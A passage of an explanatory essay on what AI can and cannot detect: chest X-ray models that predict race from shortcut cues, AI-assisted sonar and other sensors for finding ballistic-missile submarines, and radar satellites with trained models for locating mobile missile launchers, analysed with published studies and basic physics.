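The team then looked for an explanation, starting with characteristics that differ on average between racial groups. The table shows how well each characteristic predicts race without the image, and includes the image models for comparison.

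| Input | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

Body size is almost useless as a predictor, and the image models still scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar body-mass index. Weight relative to height therefore can't explain the scores, though chest shape or fat distribution still might. Breast density likewise doesn't explain the results for mammograms.

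Disease isn't a much better explanation for the models' accuracy. They performed about as well on patients whose X-rays showed nothing wrong, so they can't have depended mainly on illness. However, a model trained on data with diseases spread evenly across the groups reached only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding much of it, and the smaller training set may explain part of the drop.

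The researchers tested whether the model was using bone density to identify race, because Black patients have denser bones on average and dense bone looks bright in an X-ray. When they clipped the brightest parts of the images, the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95. A model that relied only on the brightness of bone would have failed, though the researchers acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

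The team filtered the images to test whether the cue was coarse or fine. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine texture, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. The models did well with either, even on high-pass images that the team's radiologists could no longer recognise as X-rays. This rules out a cue confined to one scale. Predictions were better than chance even from images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

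To test cropping, the team divided each image into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases the model did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. The cue is therefore not confined to a label in one corner or a single organ. Covering the regions highlighted by saliency maps lowered the AUC, but not below 0.67.

Finally, the models might have relied on differences between scanners, since hospitals with different equipment also treat different populations. But models still worked when all their training images came from one machine or one hospital, so these differences can't be the whole explanation.

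These tests mostly remove one explanation at a time, and Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of features might be partly responsible. Even with one machine, staff may position and expose patients differently. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that such choices affect the AI's results. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), the view from which staff take the X-ray is a major contributor. The same paper cites work by Burns and colleagues, who could identify race using only a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey. That fits the 4 × 4 result, because sixteen grey squares contain hardly any anatomy.

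*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and attributes the ability largely to non-biological causes. It trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, picked out White and Asian patients whose race the classifier predicted with high confidence, and searched the two groups of images for differences that people can put into words. The conclusion seems too strong, because the classifier may not have used the differences this search found.

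Deleting parts of the image gives firmer evidence. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a study of heart scans, found that a network could still distinguish Black from White patients after researchers removed the heart from the image, and did worse when they cropped the image tightly around the heart. The cues were mostly in fat under the skin and in flaws in the image. The ability is therefore better understood than it was in 2022, although none of these studies fully explains it on chest X-rays.

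### Right answers from the wrong cue

Relying on how staff took the picture is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model gets the right answer from something that merely accompanies the target in the data. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for pneumonia and COVID-19 that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. This works well if one hospital treats most of the severe cases, but it stops working well when someone uses the model elsewhere.

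Testing a model at a second hospital often reveals that it relies on a shortcut, but not if the same shortcut works there. The models that predict race passed such tests, yet part of their success seems to come from routine choices about how to take an X-ray.

Models can also learn information they weren't trained to predict. In *Reading Race*, a preprint of the race study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) replaced only the final layer of a network trained to detect disease, and trained the new layer to predict race. It scored 0.86. This doesn't show that the disease detector used race in its diagnoses, but if it did and misdiagnosed every Black patient as a result, radiologists could not tell from the images. A sonar model might similarly learn which ship made each recording. If its operators cannot perceive a cue, an opponent might also alter that cue without their noticing.

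### Accuracy without an explanation

Researchers can validate a model by measuring how often it is right, without explaining why it is right. Poplin and colleagues validated theirs on 13,025 patients and explained very little about how it worked, but that doesn't make its AUC of 0.97 less credible. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), a paper in the philosophy of medicine, argues that opacity matters to the extent that it may stop a model from working in new settings or stop doctors from making good decisions with it. On this view, a good enough track record could make up for much of the missing explanation.

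This is reasonable in a hospital, which can keep checking. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, researcher Haoran Zhang advises hospitals to train models on data from their own patients if they have enough. Korot and colleagues' result for diseased eyes shows why the checks must cover the conditions in which people will use the model.

A navy can rarely collect enough confirmed cases to validate a detector of a rival's hidden forces. A detector has to get about 300 independent cases right in a row before its owner can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. The world's navies have far fewer than 300 ballistic-missile submarines between them, repeated recordings of one boat are not independent cases, and a rival does not reveal afterwards where its boats were. A partial explanation of how the detector works is therefore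 more useful to a navy than to a hospital. If engineers can show that it depends on propeller noise, for example, the navy knows that a new propeller may defeat it.

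## Detecting missile submarines

A ballistic-missile submarine, or SSBN, is fairly easy to sink once an enemy knows where it is. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Coy, 2025), an MIT undergraduate thesis, lists attack submarines, underwater drones and missiles with torpedo warheads among the weapons that could sink one. SSBNs survive because they are quiet and the sea is large. American SSBNs carry Trident missiles with a range of about 12,000 kilometres, so they could strike Beijing from most of the Pacific or Indian Ocean, the Mediterranean or parts of the eastern Atlantic.

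According to the Naval Submarine League, an American submariners' association, ballistic missile submarines will soon carry nearly 70 per cent of the US strategic deterrent, and the new Columbia class will serve until 2080. A government that buys such boats is assuming that nobody will learn to find them for half a century. Most recent studies suggest that this assumption is reasonable. AI will probably improve sonar somewhat and do little for the other proposed sensors. The main doubts concern very large numbers of cheap sensors and unforeseen discoveries.

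### What an attacker has to do

An attacker must first detect something that might be a submarine, then classify it, since a trawler or an attack submarine is not a useful target in a disarming strike. It must then locate the submarine closely enough to aim a weapon, track it until the order to fire, and attack. To prevent retaliation, it must do this to every missile submarine at sea at roughly the same time. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that a defender can add uncertainty at each stage, so an attacker with an excellent detector may still fail at tracking.

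Even detection involves two kinds of luck. The hunter has to come within range of the boat, and the software has to decide correctly whether the data contain a submarine. Some simple mathematics describes the first. A hunter that moves at speed v and detects everything within distance R on either side sweeps an area of 2Rv each hour. If the submarine moves about unpredictably in an area A, the chance of having found it after t hours is roughly

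P = 1 − e^(−2Rvt/A)

A hunter that searches for as long as it would take to cover the whole area once has only a 63 per cent chance of finding the submarine, because the submarine may have moved into water already searched. Searching three times as long raises the chance to 95 per cent, but no length of search makes detection certain.

Suppose a hunter travels at 10 knots (18.5 kilometres an hour) and detects submarines out to 10 kilometres, a generous range against a quiet boat. It would need about nine years for a 95 per cent chance of finding one SSBN in ten million square kilometres. A hundred such hunters would need 34 days. According to Stefanick, American SSBNs have access to tens of millions of square kilometres. The first boats found would also have moved on long before the hunters found the last.

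### The passive sonar equation

Sound is the main way to find a submerged submarine, because it travels much further through seawater than light or radio waves do. Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the hunter. Engineers estimate what it can detect with an equation in decibels, a scale on which 3 decibels (dB) means a doubling of power and 10 dB a tenfold increase:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

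| Term | Meaning | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| SL, source level | Loudness of the submarine, as if measured one metre away | Quieter machinery and propellers, slower speed |
| TL, transmission loss | Weakening of the sound on its way to the hunter | Distance and the state of the sea |
| NL, noise level | Background sound from waves, shipping, animals and the hunter's own vessel | Weather, traffic, a quieter hunter |
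| AG, array gain | Benefit of using many underwater microphones to listen in one direction | Longer arrays, better combination of their signals |
| DT, detection threshold | Amount by which the signal must exceed the remaining noise before the system reports it | Longer listening, better processing, tolerance of false alarms |
| SE, signal excess | What is left over | All of the above |

By convention, the sonar has an even chance of detecting the submarine when the signal excess is zero. Suppose a hypothetical submarine has a source level of 120 dB, the background noise is 65 dB, and the sonar has an array gain of 15 dB and a threshold of 5 dB. The signal excess is then zero at a transmission loss of 120 − 65 + 15 − 5 = 65 dB.

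The distance at which the loss reaches 65 dB depends on how the sound spreads. In deep water, it may spread equally in all directions, and the loss is then 20 log₁₀ r, where r is the distance in metres. That gives a range of 1.8 kilometres. If better processing lowers the threshold by 3 dB, the range grows by 41 per cent, to 2.5 kilometres.

When the surface and the seabed trap the sound between them, it spreads more like the side of a growing cylinder. If this begins 100 metres from the submarine, the total loss at a greater distance of r metres is 20 + 10 log₁₀ r decibels. The original range is then 32 kilometres, and the same 3 dB gain about doubles it, to 63. Both calculations ignore absorption by the water and the seabed, which would shorten the longer ranges. In general, a gain of g decibels multiplies the range by 10^(g/20) for spherical spreading and by 10^(g/10) for cylindrical spreading.

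Each decibel by which builders quiet a submarine cancels a decibel gained from better processing. Stefanick expects processing to improve by less than noise falls, and thinks that passive detection ranges have been shrinking for all submarines. In 2009 two SSBNs, the British *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that ocean warming is also reducing the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

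Navies have turned increasingly to active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. But the sound has to travel out and back, so under spherical spreading a gain of 3 dB adds only 19 per cent to the range. The pulse also warns the submarine, usually from much further away than the hunter can detect the submarine.

### What AI can add to listening

A learned model mainly affects the detection threshold, though it can also improve how an array combines its signals. It might recognise a weaker trace of a pump or propeller than existing software can, or be better at rejecting sounds that resemble a submarine. It cannot change how much noise the submarine or the sea makes.

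When engineers know the statistics of a submarine's sound and the background noise, they can derive the test that detects the most signals for a given false-alarm rate, and no AI model can beat it. AI can therefore improve detection only where the processing that navies already use falls short of this ideal. It probably does fall short, because real ocean noise does not follow simple statistics, but navies do not publish by how much. Listening longer helps detect faint, steady sounds, although a simple detector needs about four times as long to pick up a sound 3 dB fainter, or half the power. Longer listening also helps only while the sound stays coherent, and the sea gradually scrambles it.

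Rejecting false alarms may be the more useful contribution. Stefanick notes that a search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour. If each of a hundred hunters makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports one in a million, the fleet gets 2,400 false contacts a day. To reduce that to two or three, the power threshold for reporting a contact must rise by about half, even in the purely random noise that the simplest detectors assume. That shortens the detection range by nearly a fifth if sound spreads spherically and by a third if it spreads cylindrically. A higher threshold also doesn't screen out fishing boats, because they are loud. A model that reliably recognised fishing boats and whales would let the navy keep a lower threshold. Recognising a rival's submarines is harder, because navies have few confirmed recordings of them.

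Sanchez (2026) argues in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, published in *International Security*, that of the much-discussed technologies, only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection of ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). Sanchez calls the advance evolutionary and thinks it highly unlikely that a threat to the boats will appear in the coming decades. Sanchez's earlier seminar abstract, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explains that the assessment is based on AI results in the unclassified literature. Secret systems may be better, though the same sonar equation applies to them.

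### Magnetism and wakes

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft have carried detectors for this distortion since the Second World War. Quantum magnetometers, which measure the field through its effect on atoms or electrons, have led to predictions that submarines will no longer be able to hide. Coy points out that navies already use these magnetometers. The company CAE supplies one for American helicopters that uses helium atoms to measure the field, and claims a range of 1,200 metres.

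The difficulty is that the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, whereas the pressure of a sound that spreads spherically weakens only in proportion to distance. A simplified formula for the greatest possible range is

d = (μ₀m / 2πB)^(1/3)

Here μ₀ is a physical constant, m is the magnetic strength of the submarine and B is the weakest field that the sensor can detect. Because of the cube root, a sensor ten times as sensitive reaches only 2.15 times as far. Coy assumes a sensitivity of about 100 femtotesla, which is that of the devices hospitals use to measure the brain's magnetic fields, and calculates a range of roughly 10 kilometres.

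That would be a large improvement on 1,200 metres, but it assumes that the submarine is the only thing disturbing the field. Coy cites airborne measurements that still fluctuated by about 0.01 nanotesla after noise suppression, a hundred times the sensitivity he assumed. With that value for B, the formula gives 2.7 kilometres. A more sensitive instrument would measure the fluctuations more precisely but would not show which of them came from a submarine. Better software might show this, and Coy names machine learning as a possible way to reduce the noise. Submarine builders can reduce a submarine's magnetism with demagnetising treatment, less magnetic materials or electrical coils.

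Coy reports that even with a detection range of 10 kilometres, covering all the oceans would take about a million floating sensors. The smaller South China Sea, at some 3.5 million square kilometres, would take only around 11,000 sensors with that range, but 150,000 with a range of 2.7 kilometres. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) describes a Chinese test of a drone-carried quantum magnetometer, published in April 2025. He notes that using it to track submarines would require a huge network in places such as the South China Sea or the Taiwan Strait.

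Satellites offer coverage without a million buoys. Their radar cannot see into seawater, so they have to look for a trace of the submarine on the surface. The most familiar trace is the pattern of waves behind a moving body. Wave theory predicts that even the longest of these waves weaken with depth by a factor of

e^(−gD/U²)

where g is the acceleration of gravity, D is the depth and U is the submarine's speed. At 100 metres and 20 knots, the factor is about one ten-thousandth. At 5 knots, a more likely speed for a boat that wants to hide, it is around 10⁻⁶⁴, far too small to measure.

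A submarine also churns the water behind it and mixes warmer layers with colder ones, and these effects fade less abruptly. Stefanick accepts that synthetic aperture radar can sometimes detect them at the surface, but finds no available evidence that it can reliably search the open ocean for deep, slow missile submarines. AI might distinguish a faint wake from ocean waves if the wake reaches the surface. The satellite must also find the submarine again on later passes, and a submarine travelling at 5 knots moves more than 200 kilometres in a day.

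The laser light used in lidar penetrates seawater, but the water absorbs and scatters it. Sanchez concludes that both lidar and sensing from space would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future.

### The case that the oceans will become transparent

Another argument for optimism about SSBNs is that sensors communicate poorly underwater. In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (September 2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor argue that the physics of the sea sharply limits "kill webs", networks that pass a target from one device to the next until something can attack it. They expect stealth to matter more than connectivity. Radio fades quickly in seawater. Sound travels at about 1.5 kilometres a second, so an acoustic message takes over a minute to cover 100 kilometres, and it can carry little data. Jones makes the same point about underwater drones in O'Connor's *Underwater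 arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (2026).

Cables and surface buoys can avoid some of these limits. China's "Transparent Ocean" plan, as Horowitz describes it, would connect seabed sensors by cable, add relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, and use AI to combine the data. The sensors and algorithms are still in research and prototyping. Horowitz considers complete transparency unlikely but takes the threat to American submarines near China seriously, because short distances and friendly coasts make such a network easier for China to build there.

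*Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University assessment by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, concluded instead that the oceans were at least likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to be transparent by the 2050s. It estimated that progress in hiding submarines would only reduce the chance of detection from "very likely" to "likely". It expected narrow passages, where Western navies have long waited for rival submarines, to lose much of their importance.

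Bradbury and colleagues chose to assess broad areas of science instead of currently popular devices. This makes some sense for a forecast three decades ahead, since a list of today's sensors would leave out later inventions. They used Intelfuze, software that helps intelligence analysts turn poor or disputed evidence into probabilities. But those probabilities can be no better than the judgements entered into it, and a forecast that does not depend on any particular sensor is almost impossible to check against physics. Sanchez's approach has the opposite weakness, because he can only rule out technologies that somebody has proposed.

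The two assessments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Sanchez shows that the known candidates probably won't expose SSBNs, while Bradbury and colleagues expect that something eventually will. A navy deciding where to send its boats next year should give more weight to Sanchez. Bradbury and colleagues' argument is harder to dismiss for a class of submarines that will serve until 2080, although it gives a shipbuilder little idea what to change.

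### A 5 per cent chance of escape

Chen reports in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* that a team led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute described an AI system that would let only one submarine in 20 escape. The team's paper appeared in August 2025 in the peer-reviewed journal Electronics Optics & Control. The system combines data from radar, sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, and other underwater sensors with measurements of temperature and salinity, and recommends what the hunters should do next.

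DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) says that the system located its target in about 95 per cent of computer simulations, including cases in which the submarine zigzagged or released decoys. DW also says that the system can detect 95 per cent of even the stealthiest submarines. That is a much larger claim, because the simulation results depend on the programmers' assumptions about how quiet a submarine is and how well it evades detection.

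DW does not say how large the search area was or how the hunters first learned that a submarine was there, and both affect what the result means. Suppose a ship's crew spots a periscope and calls a helicopter. After an hour, a submarine moving at 10 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,100 square kilometres. The circle grows to 39,000 square kilometres after six hours and 620,000 after a day. An algorithm that finds 95 per cent of boats within an hour of a sighting could still be of little use for finding SSBNs in mid-ocean.

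If the simulation starts after first contact, its 5 per cent is the chance of escaping a pursuit that has already begun. The chance that an SSBN survives a whole patrol also depends on how often the hunters make contact. If they find one boat in 50 and catch 95 per cent of those, about 98 per cent of all boats survive. The result would be far more alarming if the simulation started with no information and covered a whole sea, but the published reports do not support that reading. DW also gives no false-alarm rate, and helicopters sent after whales would not be available to pursue a real submarine.

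Others have raised doubts about the equipment. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a British defence institute, wrote that such a result would require layers of connected active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on the targets' signatures. Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that a fully integrated system was an interesting goal but currently seemed optimistic. DW also suggests that the publicity may be psychological warfare. The paper may still be sound research on how to conduct a pursuit, which matters to any warship with a helicopter.

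### SensorMAX in the Pacific

In July 2026, the US Navy tested SensorMAX, software from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, at RIMPAC, a large multinational exercise near Hawaii. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that helicopters dropped sonar buoys and sent their data to the software, which helped the crews identify targets. This is better evidence than a simulation that the equipment can work at sea.

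Lockheed Martin says that SensorMAX lets a crew monitor eight buoys at once, double the number that older equipment allows. It also says that operators on the ground can label a new sound, retrain the model in under five minutes and send a small update back to the aircraft. Peck gives no independent measurement of either claim, and no detection probability, false-alarm rate or description of the submarines involved. Without those, the trial cannot show whether SensorMAX finds submarines that a trained crew would have missed.

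If the company is right about the eight buoys, the gain is useful but familiar. Each buoy's detection range stays the same, but twice as many buoys cover twice the area. Increasing the range of each original buoy by 41 per cent would have the same effect, and would take a 3 dB gain under spherical spreading. The software could match that gain by saving labour, provided that the helicopter carries enough buoys and the crew can deal with the extra alarms.

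Rapid retraining would help with distribution shift, since an enemy submarine may sound different from anything in the training data, but someone has to label the new sounds. After an exercise, the navy can check the labels against where its submarines actually were. In war, an operator who labels a decoy or a merchant ship as a new submarine could spread that mistake to every aircraft in minutes, and the aircraft would then appear to confirm each other's reports. A good test would compare crews with and without SensorMAX against a quiet submarine whose position only the referees know, and count both missed detections and false alarms.

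### If research itself speeds up

So far the sceptics have judged sensors that people can build or at least imagine. An OpenAI paper by Pruet and colleagues raises the possibility that AI will change how quickly new ones arrive. They ask readers to consider a world in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing research ten times as fast. Ten years at that pace would bring a century's progress, so by 2040 the science would be where it would otherwise have been in 2130, fifty years after the planned retirement of the Columbia class. The last of the twelve boats would not yet have made its first deployment.

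Pruet and colleagues offer this as a scenario and do not predict when it might happen. It still shows a weakness in arguments that progress has been slow. A navy can install new sonar software every year, while a submarine's hull has to last for decades. Faster research would help both sides, as Stefanick would point out, but the side that hides cannot quickly replace much of what it has already built.

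Faster research does not change how sound spreads or how a magnetic field weakens with distance. A thousandfold improvement in a magnetometer still gives only a tenfold increase in range, and less if natural fluctuations drown out the signal. Nor can research lower the detection threshold below that of the ideal test. A lack of data and feedback may be another obstacle. According to the paper, recent history shows that deep learning solves problems for which people can measure success and supply enough data and computing power. A navy hunting a rival's SSBNs has few recordings and can seldom find out whether it was right. An AI researcher could design a thousand experiments overnight, but ships would still have to carry them out at sea.

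Physics limits a sensor's range much more than its price, which leaves open the possibility of finding submarines with many cheap sensors. At the 1.8-kilometre range of the earlier example, a buoy covers about 10 square kilometres, so a million buoys would cover 10 million. At 10,000 dollars each, they would cost 10 billion dollars, roughly a tenth of the more than 97 billion that the Naval Submarine League gives for replacing America's SSBNs. The buoys would drift, run out of power and be visible to everyone, and they would have to report by satellite. If each buoy made a million decisions an hour and only one decision in a billion was a false alarm, they would still produce a thousand false alarms an hour. Research that made buoys cheap and durable and cut false alarms by another factor of a thousand would seriously threaten SSBNs, even if each buoy's detection range stayed the same as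 today's.

A navy could also follow each SSBN from its port instead of searching the ocean for it. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* treats drones that can do this as inevitable, because a slow, quiet drone is hard to hear and an SSBN that used active sonar to look for it would reveal itself. Speed is currently an obstacle. An SSBN can travel at up to 20 knots, or 37 kilometres an hour. Horowitz gives 15 kilometres an hour for America's Orca drone and 13 for Australia's Ghost Shark. The Chinese navy's largest designs supposedly reach 37, but at that speed they would cover their claimed range of 18,500 kilometres in three weeks, and SSBN patrols usually last longer.

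The drone must also stay close to a quiet boat and report the boat's position. Stefanick's objection to tags that an enemy might attach to a submarine's hull also applies to drones, since a signal strong enough to reach the attacker could also alert the defender. A drone could surface to transmit, but it might lose the boat while doing so. Engineers may solve some of these problems, and small improvements in speed, batteries and sonar would add up when following a submarine in a way that they do not when searching the open ocean.

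### Unequal boats and unequal seas

An advance in detection may matter a good deal against one country's submarines and hardly at all against another's. Cote (2019) writes that undersea geography "to some degree" determines how easily nuclear submarines can hide or be found. The following comparison comes mainly from Stefanick.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where SSBNs operate | Open Atlantic and Pacific | Barents and Kara Seas, Sea of Okhotsk, waters near Kamchatka | South China Sea and Yellow Sea, possibly the East China Sea and Bohai Gulf |
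| Noise | Ohio class probably the quietest in the world | Newer Borei class may be close to American levels | Estimates conflict, but newer boats are probably quieter |
| Main protection | Distance and silence | Home waters defended by ships, aircraft and attack submarines | The same, with many bases and sensors nearby |

Russia and China keep their boats in defended waters close to home, known as bastions, partly because American attack submarines might otherwise detect them as they left port or passed allied territory. Bastions are much smaller than the open ocean and so easier to search. Under the assumptions used earlier, a single hunter would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a boat in 100,000 square kilometres after 34 days. A hundred hunters would need the same time to have that chance in ten million square kilometres. But the single hunter would have to survive those 34 days among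 mines and the aircraft and submarines looking for it.

China's missile submarines are probably the most exposed. DW counts at least six SSBNs in the Jin class, China's main type, and only some are at sea at any time, so an attacker has fewer to find. DW adds that they have mainly had to operate from shallow waters near Hainan, where enemy sensors can easily locate them. The evidence on their noise is less clear. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated the Jin class as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, while a Chinese source from the same decade claimed it was as quiet as the American Los Angeles class. A retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the boats were too quiet for America to be sure of finding them in a crisis.

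An extra 3 dB could therefore help an American submarine off Hainan, but it would be almost useless to a Chinese one looking for an Ohio-class boat in the middle of the Pacific. It would still not make a disarming attack on China sensible. The attacker has to find every boat at sea, and America had 50 attack submarines at the end of the 2022 fiscal year, down from 96 in 1985. China's land-based missiles would also remain. Glaser (2025) describes American prospects for limiting the damage from such a war as poor and declining in *The end of MAD?*, which introduces a set of studies on nuclear retaliation.

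Better sensors can help a defender more directly. A country can lay cables and sensors near its own ports, repair them and protect them with aircraft, none of which is easy off an enemy's coast. Stefanick concludes that new technology is more likely to protect SSBNs than to threaten them over the next 20 years. An SSBN can also use AI to listen for hunters. If both sides have equally good sonar and both improve by 3 dB, the quieter boat still hears the other first. In Russia and China, better undersea defences could also free ships and attack submarines that now guard the bastions, which may worry neighbouring countries.

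The greatest danger in a crisis may be that a conventional attack destroys nuclear forces by accident. American submarines fighting a conventional war near China would hunt attack submarines in the same waters as ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). Suppose a model labels ten contacts as attack submarines, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being an SSBN. If the navy sinks all ten, the chance of destroying at least one SSBN is about 40 per cent. Chinese leaders would see part of their nuclear force disappear and could not know that a classifier had made a mistake. Stefanick cites advice that American leaders should consider limiting anti-submarine operations that threaten Chinese SSBNs, even if this hampers the conventional war.

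A government that believed the 5 per cent claim, however weak the evidence, might send more SSBNs to sea at the start of a crisis, and its rival could mistake the departures for preparations to attack. The government might also give captains more freedom to fire if they lost contact with home. Either step would be hard to reverse with a technical argument about search areas.

A captain who discovers a drone behind his submarine has to act on even less information. The drone might belong to a navy that is trailing every SSBN before a first strike, or it might be mapping the seabed. Destroying it would reveal his position and perhaps start a fight, but if he ignores it he may lose his boat. He can also try to outrun it, which would probably work against most of today's drones.

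## Finding mobile missile launchers with radar satellites

A government can also hide nuclear missiles on land by mounting them on large trucks that leave their garrisons and keep moving. Satellites are more useful against these mobile launchers than against submarines, because radio waves pass through cloud but not through seawater. Radar images and trained models have made large areas much quicker to search, so a country with only a handful of launchers is more vulnerable. Disarming a country that has a hundred is far harder, because the attacker must find nearly all of them at once and hit them before they move.

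### How radar builds a picture from orbit

A radar beam spreads by an angle of roughly λ/L, where λ is the wavelength and L is the length of the antenna. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres and an antenna 5 metres long, the beam is 3.6 kilometres wide at a distance of 600 kilometres. A simple radar would therefore blur together everything across that width.

Synthetic aperture radar uses the satellite's own motion to sharpen the picture. The satellite sends out thousands of pulses a second and records the strength of each echo and its phase, which is the point that the wave has reached in its cycle. A parked truck stays in the beam while the satellite flies about 3.6 kilometres. Over that stretch the distance to the truck changes slightly, so the phase of its echo changes too, in a pattern that depends on the truck's position. For each point on the ground, a computer undoes the expected pattern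 and adds up the echoes. The result is as sharp as if the antenna were kilometres long. The smallest detail along the flight path is

λR/(2D) = L/2, where D = λR/L

Here R is the distance to the ground and D is the length of path over which the satellite collects echoes. In the example, the resolution is 2.5 metres. The distance cancels out because a truck further away stays in the beam for longer. A satellite can get a sharper image by turning its beam to stay on one place, but it then covers less ground.

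This assumes the truck is standing still. If it is moving towards or away from the satellite at 10 metres a second, its echoes match those of a parked truck somewhere else, and the computer draws it about 800 metres from its real position. An analyst might see a smear in a field beside an empty road. Further processing can correct the error once an analyst recognises the smear as a vehicle. Radar of this wavelength also can't detect a truck inside a tunnel or under a metal roof, and it penetrates little foliage.

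### Tracks that no photograph shows

An ordinary radar image shows only how strong the echoes were. Coherent change detection also uses their phase, comparing it between two passes along almost the same orbit. Each small patch of ground returns the combined echo of many stones and clods, which stays the same if nothing moves between the passes. A truck driving over the patch pushes each stone by a different amount. A shift of just under 4 millimetres towards the satellite changes the phase of a 3-centimetre wave by a quarter of a cycle, so the combined echo is quite different on the second pass, though its brightness may hardly change and a photograph may show nothing.

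The computer measures the agreement between the passes as coherence:

γ = |Σ s₁s₂*| / √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are complex numbers giving the strength and phase of the same pixel on the two passes. The asterisk reverses the sign of the phase, so that only the phase difference remains when the two are multiplied. The sums run over a small window of neighbouring pixels. A value of 1 means the ground is undisturbed, and a value near 0 means something has disturbed it. On a map of γ, a vehicle's tracks appear as dark lines.

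The window has to be small, or it will blur a narrow track into its surroundings, but a small window gives a noisy estimate. With nine independent pixels, even completely scrambled ground gives a coherence of about 0.3 on average, by chance. Rain, blowing sand and plants moving in the wind also lower coherence, so the method works best in dry, bare country and poorly in farmland or forest. It also can't trace vehicles along paved roads, because they leave no tracks there.

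People can't see the disturbance directly, but they can check the calculation, as they can with a range-Doppler map. They can be less sure what made the tracks, because the map shows only that something crossed the ground between two satellite passes, which may be days apart. The map can help analysts find a hidden garage, but it isn't enough for a missile crew to target a launcher.

### What a trained model adds

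The main benefit of a model is speed. In 2017 a team at the University of Missouri searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites, which are bases for shooting down aircraft. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), summarising the work in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, report that a neural network cut the area people had to check to about 135 square kilometres, spread over some 2,100 candidate locations. Checking these took about 42 minutes on average, 81 times faster than a search by eye without the network, which would therefore have taken some 57 hours.

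Cannaday and colleagues then tried to reduce false reports. They trained a newer network on 101 Chinese sites outside the search area and ran it over 19.7 million overlapping pieces of the images. It found all 16 known sites, along with 338 places that were not missile sites. They next trained separate detectors for the parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and used another small network to judge whether a candidate had the right parts close together. This kept all 16 sites and reduced the false reports to 39. A stricter version left 11 false reports but missed one site.

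The improvement is real but probably somewhat overstated. The team tried more than 200 combinations of methods and reported those that scored best on the same 16 sites, so the best combination would probably do less well in a new region. The 16 are also only the known sites. Two of them were found only during the 2017 search, and there may be others that neither the networks nor people have detected.

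Both studies used ordinary satellite images rather than radar, and their targets, air-defence sites, are far easier to find than a single truck because they stay in one place and have a recognisable layout. In testing, Cannaday and colleagues' detector for launch vehicles wrongly flagged about 0.6 per cent of other image pieces. At that rate, using it alone to search 10,000 square kilometres for a truck parked by itself, with pieces 32 metres across that overlap by half, would mean checking 39 million pieces and getting about 240,000 false alarms before neighbouring ones were merged. False alarms fell so sharply in the China search because a real site has several parts in one place, whereas a launcher hidden in a wood has far fewer features to detect.

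### One hundred launchers in a million tiles

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker divides its territory into 1,000,000 image tiles. The model detects 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly reports 0.1 per cent of the other tiles. It gives

100 × 0.95 = 95 true reports

999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false reports

Only 95 of about 1,095 reports, or roughly 9 per cent, are real. To make half of them real, the attacker would need to cut the false-alarm rate to about one tile in 10,500. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each report would need three hours, and by then some of the launchers would have driven away. Confirmation by a second kind of sensor would remove many of the false reports, but it would not find the five launchers that the model missed, because nobody would know to look for them.

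Knowing where to search can help more than a better detector. If years of surveillance had shown that the launchers only use 20,000 of the tiles, the same model would produce about 20 false reports instead of 1,000, and 83 per cent of its reports would be correct. The launchers' owner could counter this by keeping some hiding places unused until a crisis.

### From a sighting to a strike

A radar satellite can observe a place only while passing over it. If each satellite gets two usable looks at a place every day, ten satellites provide a look every 72 minutes on average, and a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can cover 48 kilometres in that time. A look every ten minutes would take 72 evenly spaced satellites. In practice, passes often come in bunches, and because orbits are predictable, a launcher crew can plan to move during the gaps.

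The weapon also takes time to arrive. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) cites a 1988 analysis that found the US Air Force could cut the time needed to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. An intercontinental missile then flies for about half an hour. In those 42 minutes, a launcher can travel 28 kilometres, so if it can go in any direction, it may be anywhere in an area of nearly 2,500 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys a launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 87 to cover that area, or about ten if the launcher has to stay on one road.

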